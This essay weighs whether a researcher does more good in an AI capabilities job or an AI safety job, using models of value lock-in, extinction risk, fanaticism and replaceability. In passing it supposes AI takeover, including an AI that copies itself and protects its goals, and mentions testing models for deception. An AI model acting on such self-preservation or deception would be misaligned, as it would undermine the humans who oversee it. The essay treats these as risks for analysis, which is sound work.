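There are also reasons to think that values could last far longer than they have in the past. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make possible. It defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and lock-in as a drop in uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future, after which far fewer outcomes remain plausible.

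They argue that because computers can correct copying errors, an institution could store a detailed set of values, or a whole artificial mind that holds them, for millions of years without losing anything. It could keep copies in many places in case of accidents. AI systems could then do all the institution's work, so it would not depend on people with other ambitions. If the systems' goals began to drift, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask it to judge. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, it could survive natural disasters and stop rivals from arming themselves.

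Past governments have fallen to invasion or rebellion, changed course when their leaders died, or lost control as new technology changed society. Finnveden and colleagues argue that all of these causes of change could become much less important. Immortal rulers may matter less than one would expect, though. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

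Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They are most confident about a few million years on Earth, since a society willing to give up growth and new technology could avoid most causes of change. But they can't rule out every way in which an AI's goals might drift. They stress that they are discussing what is feasible, which may be very different from what is likely.

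MacAskill thinks lasting effects are fairly likely. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how rulers could extend a small initial advantage. A world government secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill expects this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

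The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any of this would be permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. But a limit that distant doesn't change the choice between the two jobs. Even a 1 per cent chance of locking in values for a million years gives an expected 10,000 years of influence, well above the break-even horizon of 28 years.

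Defenders of the fading argument say that supporters of safety work have the burden of proof. They point out that it isn't fair to compare the short-term effects of faster AI with the long-term effects of safer AI, because both might have long-term effects. For example, faster AI might lead to a permanently larger population. They also argue that a delay is pointless if AI eventually takes control anyway.

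The same standard should apply to both sides. According to MacAskill, an action has the right kind of lasting influence if things could easily have gone otherwise, the effect lasts for much of civilisation's lifetime, and we can predict whether it makes the future better or worse. An AI takeover seems to meet the first two conditions. An AI powerful enough to displace humanity would not age, could copy itself exactly and would have reason to protect its goals. A delay that gives researchers time to align such a system could permanently change which values prevail, even if AI runs everything either way. Nobody has described an equally clear way for a slightly earlier arrival to make the population permanently larger.

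The third condition is harder to meet. MacAskill notes that the long-term case against an AI takeover rests on a judgement that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason to think we can make that judgement but can't say whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. Supporters of safety work have a good answer to the claim that its effects will fade, but they still have to show that those effects are good.

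If the effects of both jobs do fade, the comparison depends on how each job affects people alive today, and the safety job leads by only four or five to one. The fading argument can therefore favour capabilities work, but only if combined with a low estimate of what safety research or extra time achieves.

### If the danger never ends

Good values are of little use if their owners die out a few centuries later. Thorstad, a philosopher, examines this problem in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he takes from Ord. Humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

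v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth almost 1,000.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk but cannot change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

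f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of lowering this century's risk depends on the fraction removed, whatever the starting level. Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. Removing a tenth of it is worth ten years, and removing all of it is worth only a century.

People who expect a high risk in every century should value each percentage point of risk reduction less. Removing one point this century is worth five years if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 50 years if it is 2 per cent, because humanity would probably last much longer afterwards. Many people who call existential risk the world's most important problem also believe it is very high, and Thorstad shows that the second belief can undermine the first.

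Growth in the value of future centuries makes less difference than one might hope. Suppose value grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century from now is 100 times as valuable as this one. Removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is then worth half of the present century's value. It is worth 4.5 times that century's value if value grows with the square of time, and about 60 times if it grows with the cube. Without growth, lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five ninths of the present century's value.

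If humanity survives the arrival of AI and then faces a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, it can expect about 500 good years. The researcher would then do about 18 times as much good in the safety job as in the capabilities job, instead of 36,000 times. The two jobs would do equal good only if the continuing risk were around 3.6 per cent a year, or 97 per cent a century. So Thorstad's result removes the astronomical gain from safety work, but it doesn't favour capabilities work unless safety work is much less effective than in the example. The result could matter more to a donor choosing between AI safety and global poverty.

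The usual reply is that humanity is living through a time of perils, after which the risk will fall sharply. Thorstad assumes that the risk is 20 per cent a century for N centuries and then drops, and calculates how many centuries of value someone gains by removing a tenth of the risk in the first century alone.

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
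| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The gain is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to having a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on staying alive. If it lasts a year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, so you might as well enjoy the time you have.

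Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People may become wiser, but he finds no detailed account of how this would make humanity thousands of times safer. Countries would take more of the harm into account if they all acted as one, but the stakes for China and India would rise less than sevenfold, because each has more than 15 per cent of the world's population. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but an AI able to conquer Earth could probably reach Mars too. He also questions Aschenbrenner's hope that richer societies will buy enough safety, because in Aschenbrenner's model consumption causes the danger, whereas the risks people fear most come from new technology.

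But Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that matters most here, that AI will end the dangerous period. A well-aligned superintelligence might detect and prevent later threats, and the institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe would be built to survive. Even a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 safe centuries is worth 100 centuries in expectation, far more than the five humanity could otherwise expect. This possibility is also a reason to hurry capabilities work, but in the earlier timing model, nine hours less exposure to other dangers adds very little.

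### Whether long-run effects are predictable

Even housing policy experts, who have plenty of data, disagree about a policy's effects over the next 20 or 30 years. The writer who favours acceleration argues that nobody would accept a ruinous war because someone had calculated that it would bring great benefits over the next billion years, and that we should be just as sceptical of claims about AI's effects in the far future. The writer also sees no reason to think that Britain would have done better in the long run by industrialising more cautiously.

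The Industrial Revolution did not threaten to kill everyone within a few years, so it is a poor guide to whether caution about AI is worthwhile. The comparison with housing is better, but most policies have unpredictable effects because later events keep changing them, while extinction cannot be undone. Lock-in could make other effects last too, but we would still need to know whether they were good or bad.

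Safety research could have bad long-run effects. Reliable alignment might let a dictator replace officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders, with AI systems that always obey. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the army and the Politburo with copies of himself, and thinks people who become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. A world that narrowly avoids a catastrophe may also be badly governed, so its future may be worse than average.

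In an expected-value calculation, a slight tendency in one direction is enough. Suppose human control has a 50.1 per cent chance of being better than AI control by the value of a whole good future, and a 49.9 per cent chance of being worse by the same amount. Human control is then better on average by 0.2 per cent of a good future. Over a million years, that difference is worth 2,000 good years, about 70 times the break-even horizon.

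However, no evidence could show that the chance is 50.1 per cent rather than 49.9. Some people would treat the two possibilities as equal and let them cancel out. Others would refuse to give any probability, and the calculation would then have no answer. In either case the long future gives the researcher no reason to choose the safety job.

The unpredictability of the far future gives her no reason to choose the capabilities job either. Capabilities work leaves less time for safety research, so it also changes who controls the future, and it is just as hard to say whether that change is good. Someone who ignores the far future because it is unpredictable should also ignore the extra years of spacefaring civilisation that might come from starting sooner. Unpredictability weakens the case for both jobs and leaves her to compare their effects on people in the near future, which are easier to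 estimate.

The best reason to expect safety work to have good long-run effects is that people who survive and remain in control can correct their mistakes, even if nobody knows yet what the best future looks like. But preventing an AI takeover is not enough to ensure this, because a dictator or a hasty treaty could still lock in the future before those mistakes are corrected.

### Survival or quality

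The simple argument leaves out futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe but does far worse than it could have. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the value of the future as the product of two numbers, S and F. S is the probability that humanity avoids extinction, a takeover or anything else that would leave the future with almost no value. F is how good the future would be if humanity avoids these outcomes, as a fraction of the best we could feasibly achieve.

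He illustrates this with S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, which he says is close to his own view. Making survival certain would add 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent. The second gain is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

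Nobody can solve either problem completely, so the value of a small improvement is more useful for choosing a job than the value of a complete solution. One percentage point of quality is worth S/F times as much as one percentage point of survival. The last column of the table gives this ratio.

| Survival (S) | Quality (F) | Relative size of the quality problem | Value of one point of quality, in points of survival |
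|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 | 99 |

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote some of the essays in the series with him, defend a low value for F by arguing that the best futures are a narrow target. A world with great wealth and none of today's obvious problems might still be far from the best possible. They also doubt that later generations will find that target without help. MacAskill adds that most people already have strong selfish reasons to prevent a catastrophe, so fewer work on the quality of the distant future.

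If F is 10 per cent, preventing a catastrophe does only a tenth as much good as it would if survival guaranteed the best future. Reaching that future nine hours sooner also does only a tenth as much good, so F cancels out when we compare the two jobs, and the break-even horizon is still 28 years. A low F is therefore a reason to consider jobs that improve the quality of the future, but not a reason to prefer capabilities work to work on survival.

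Some of those jobs are in AI safety. MacAskill suggests preventing small groups from seizing power, making AI accept human correction, and giving it good values that it can reflect on. He also proposes work on how people will govern space and what rights digital minds should have. The full series, MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), also proposes slowing the intelligence explosion (the rapid progress that might follow once AI can improve itself), whereas most capabilities work would speed it up.

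It is less clear how much one person can do about quality. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that quality is about as high a priority as survival. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes its proposals as potential actions that nobody has examined in depth. With S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, someone working on quality would need to raise F by about 0.0004 percentage points to do as much good as the safety worker, who raises the chance of survival by 0.003 percentage points. That is a small increase, but nobody yet knows which projects would achieve it.

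## Whether to choose by marginal impact at all

If a safety worker raises the probability of a good future by 0.003 percentage points, there is a 99.997 per cent chance that her career makes no difference to whether that future arrives. The case for her job rests on multiplying the remaining 0.003 per cent by the enormous value of that future. Some people distrust any choice made this way. Others think it matters whether a person causes harm or only fails to prevent it, regardless of which job has the higher expected value.

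### Long odds and large payoffs

The worry about long odds applies even if only people alive today count. In that case, the capabilities job has an 80 per cent chance of saving about 62,000 lives, while the safety job has one chance in 35,000 of saving eight billion. The safety job saves more lives on average, but a researcher who takes it will almost certainly save nobody. Counting future people would increase the payoff without changing these odds.

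Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fantastic reward. However little you believe him, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that this kind of conclusion is hard to avoid. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and lower the probability by 0.1 per cent of its current value. Every trade looks excellent, since it adds so much life for a tiny extra risk. After 50,000 trades the person dies that night, holding a ticket for an unimaginably long life that had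 less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

Anyone who wants to avoid that ending has to refuse at least one of the trades, turning down a larger reward, no matter how much larger, to avoid a 0.1 per cent fall in the probability of getting a reward. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and they call accepting all the trades recklessness. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Expected-value reasoning leads to recklessness if value has no upper limit, and to timidity if it has one.

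Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts something close to recklessness because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One problem is that they can make the right choice depend on remote events that nobody can affect. If value has an upper limit, for example, the value of another billion happy lives depends on how much value history already contains, so the researcher might need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before she could choose a job.

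Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, draws the opposite lesson. People who always maximise expected utility will in some situations almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason, so he recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. But people can divide any risk into small pieces. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, so driving one mile carries about a one-in-500-million chance, and a driver who treated each mile's risk as zero would never put on a seat belt.

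*Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends Monton's approach by judging repeated actions together. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, which is high enough to justify wearing a seat belt on every trip. The post applies the same reasoning to groups. In the earlier example, 1,000 more safety researchers would cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, which is too much to round down to zero. A commenter objected that a driver controls her own later trips, whereas a researcher has little influence over what other researchers do. So someone could wear a seat belt and still ignore her own small effect on the risk from AI without being inconsistent.

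But one in 35,000 is not very small by everyday standards. At the rate above, it is the chance of dying in about 14,000 miles of driving. "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" points out that people routinely guard against one-in-a-million dangers. Pilots rehearse for engine failures, although these cause a fatal crash in fewer than one flight in a million. In an election with n voters, a single vote has between a 1/n and a 10/n chance of deciding the result. If the safety worker's effect were 1,000 times smaller than in the example, it would still be about as likely to matter as a vote in an election with 35 million to 350 million voters.

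Wearing a seat belt and voting require almost no sacrifice, however, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues that these examples therefore can't justify large sacrifices for long odds. The researcher gives up the good she could have done in the other job. If she cares only about people alive today, that means giving up a very good chance of saving a small city, and she can't use the comparison with seat belts to decide whether to do so.

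Donors have a much smaller chance of making a difference. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill estimate, fairly conservatively, that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers existential risk by about one in 100,000. At that rate, $10,000 lowers it by one in ten billion, which even *Most\* small probabilities aren’t pascalian* concedes may be small enough to worry about. A small donor who shares the worry has to regard the gift as part of a larger effort, or give to something else.

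How well anyone knows the probability may matter more than its size. One commenter on that post argued that the odds of casting a decisive vote come from tested models, while Pascal's mugger offers a number that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of a safety worker's effect are closer to the mugger's number than to the voter's, since they multiply several guesses, each possibly off by a factor of ten. The post's approach would be to lower the estimate instead of discarding it. If the researcher suspects that one in 35,000 is 100 times too high, she can use one in 3.5 million, and the safety job still does more good if the good future lasts longer than 2,800 years. But someone whose choice depends on a one-in-a-billion effect and a billion-year future has good reason to distrust the calculation.

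### Causing harm and failing to help

Most people think it is wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient to give his organs to five others, even though four more people would live. On such moral views, causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent an equal one, and doing the same amount of good elsewhere does not make up for the harm.

Such a view could rule out the capabilities job even when the job saves lives on balance. Counting only people alive today, the job saves about 50,000 lives in expectation by bringing better medicine nine hours sooner. In the doubling model, it also takes nine hours away from safety research, which raises the risk of extinction by 0.00028 percentage points and causes about 22,000 deaths in expectation. The net gain is nearly 30,000 lives, but someone who thinks causing a death is three times as bad as failing to prevent one should still refuse the job.

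Unlike the surgeon, the researcher would slightly raise a risk that everyone faces, and many other people would have to make bad decisions before anyone died. Most of us accept imposing small risks on others, as we do when we drive. But voters can change traffic laws, and they have had little say over AI. Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic late in 2025, argues in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that private firms, including Anthropic, should not be able to expose all of humanity to such a danger.

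Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, answer that people who die because nobody did enough safety research lose as much as people who die because somebody sped AI up. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) also says it is too dogmatic to hold that nobody may ever do harm as part of a plan to do more good, since many ordinary actions carry risks. But the organisation is wary of such plans because people can use them to justify unethical acts. A consequentialist can share that concern, because someone who wants an exciting and well-paid job is likely to overestimate the good it will do, and a rule against harmful work guards against that mistake.

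The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it counts mostly against the capabilities job when a researcher is choosing between the two offers. A researcher who turns that job down fails to bring new medicine slightly sooner, but few people would call that killing. Campaigners for a compulsory pause are in a weaker position, because stopping someone else's rescue is closer to causing harm than declining to join it. They therefore need to be more confident that a delay would save lives.

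### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered work on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to a keener man who will make faster progress. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams took this as a sign that judging only by results is flawed, because it gives no proper place to George's deepest commitments.

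80,000 Hours thinks this defence is weak for jobs at AI companies. An offer is some evidence that the researcher would do the work better than the runner-up, so if the work is harmful, she would do more harm than the runner-up would. High salaries and quick hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case one more good candidate increases the total work done. The organisation also sees a strong common-sense case for refusing harmful work even if someone else is certain to do it.

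In a 2014 paper, MacAskill used replaceability to defend high-paying but morally controversial careers for people who give away much of their pay. He argued that if they turned the job down, the employer would hire someone else and the harm would happen anyway, but the replacement would probably not make the donations.

Jonathan Glover, another philosopher, attacked the related excuse that one person's share is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits rob 100 unarmed villagers of their lunch, each bandit taking one bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers go just as hungry. Derek Parfit considered two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Like the two teams who proved the same conjecture, neither shooter individually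 changed the outcome. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

The same thing can happen in a research field. Suppose that all 10,000 capabilities workers would like AI to arrive later, because an extra year would make a good outcome one percentage point more likely. A worker who leaves delays AI by nine hours and makes a good outcome 0.001 percentage points more likely, which few people would give up a career for. If 1,000 left together, the work would take about 11 years instead of ten, and the chance of a good outcome would rise by about 1.1 points. Even the people who left might prefer that, yet nobody leaves. Replaceability makes this worse, because each worker may be right that her company could easily replace her, even though companies could not easily replace all 1,000.

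If everyone who worries about AI left the companies, however, people who do not worry about it would control the most powerful systems. One defender of capabilities work thinks this danger outweighs the small amount of time their departure would gain.

Companies reason about one another in much the same way. The table gives made-up risks of catastrophe for a fairly careful company and its rival.

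| | Rival races | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 20% | 12% |
| Company waits | 22% | 5% |

If its rival is going to race, the careful company lowers the risk by two percentage points by racing too. If each company expects the other to race, both will race and the risk will be 20 per cent, when it would have been 5 per cent if both had waited. A company that cares only about safety would wait if it were sure its rival would too, so a trustworthy agreement would be enough to stop it from racing. A company that cares more about profits or power than about seven percentage points of risk will race even if its rival waits, and only enforcement will stop it.

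Carlsmith believes that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that somebody else may build it anyway. He supports coordination and enforcement to prevent anyone from building it until people know much better how to do so safely. He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, because some developers say they will go ahead whatever others do. One reader thought the post made a full case against working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion, and suggested that he work for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections differently. The first reader has a point about the alternatives. People solve this kind of problem by acting together, so someone who takes it seriously should at least consider working on agreements.

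### What a real job adds

The discussion so far has counted only the direct effects of each job, but jobs also change the people who do them. Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. He thought his background suited the task unusually well, and he expected to learn a great deal from seeing AI development up close after years of writing about it from a distance. He thinks there is a double-digit percent chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He guesses that Anthropic does more good than harm, but even if it did more harm, he would not treat that as decisive if his own work there did good.

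80,000 Hours ranks frontier companies among the best places to gain skills and contacts for AI safety, and considers such skills and contacts especially valuable early in a career. The researcher might therefore plan to spend two years in the capabilities job and the next eight in safety. On the earlier figures, if an extra year before AI is worth one percentage point, she would lose 0.0006 points by doing less safety work and 0.0002 points by shortening the time before AI. She would have to be about a third more effective in the remaining eight years to make up for it. If there is an even chance that she never switches, she would have to be about three times as effective. She should also compare what she would learn there with what she could learn elsewhere, such as at a company that builds medical products on existing models.

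People who plan to switch have several reasons to stay. Pay at these companies often rewards long service, and people pick up their colleagues' opinions. Until May 2024 OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and Anthropic once had similar secret agreements, which it has since dropped. 80,000 Hours advises people who join to keep friends and savings outside the company and to be ready to quit.

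Before he joined, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares fall. A commenter on his LessWrong post asked why he would accept shares at all, since someone who evaluates a model's character should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith had acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. Declining shares seems sensible for the researcher too, because a test for deception is only useful if the person running it is willing to report bad results.

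Influence over the company is a less reliable reason to join. 80,000 Hours treats it as a bonus, because complaints and resignations often achieve nothing and can backfire. Several safety staff left OpenAI in spring 2024, reportedly after the company failed to give their team the computing power it had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. But people who leave can still use what they learned there. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the examples of Jade Leung, who left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left and founded the AI Futures Project.

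A capabilities worker could also earn to give, donating part of a high salary. If an extra year is worth one percentage point, ten years of her work would lower the chance of a good outcome by 0.001 points, while ten years of safety work would raise it by 0.003. To match the safety job, her donations would have to pay for about 1.3 extra safety researchers, each as good as she would have been, for the whole ten years. That is possible on some salaries, but only if the field is short of money rather than people. Even then, the donations would not satisfy someone who thinks that good done elsewhere cannot make up for harm.

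80,000 Hours recommends avoiding jobs that make models more powerful, including work on architectures and optimisers, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership. It considers work on fine-tuning and applications less likely to speed up advanced AI. That view dates from 2024 and may be outdated, because the training that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026 was reinforcement learning, which usually comes after a model's initial training.

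### The researcher's decision

The table shows which job the earlier figures favour on different moral views, and what would change the answer.

| What she believes | Better job | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Future people count fully, and so do long odds | Safety | A short future, or safety work with almost no effect |
| Only people alive today count | Safety, by four or five to one | Being much easier to replace in safety, or much better at capabilities |
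| Chances below one in 10,000 count for nothing | Capabilities | Judging safety researchers' work as a group |
| Causing harm is far worse than failing to help | Safety | Good evidence that faster AI adds no danger |

The third view favours capabilities partly because it also ignores the harm. Nine hours less safety research raises the risk by only about one in 360,000, which is below the threshold of one in 10,000. That threshold is hard to defend, because it would rule out many precautions that people consider sensible. With a threshold of one in a million, both effects would count and the safety job would again be the better choice.

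If personal fit matters most, she should check her assumption that she would be about equally good at both jobs. She would learn more from a few months on a safety project than from any estimate. She could also ask the safety team what happened the last time its tests found a problem. If managers released the model anyway, her effect on p may be close to zero, and she might do more good at a government institute or an independent testing organisation than in either job.
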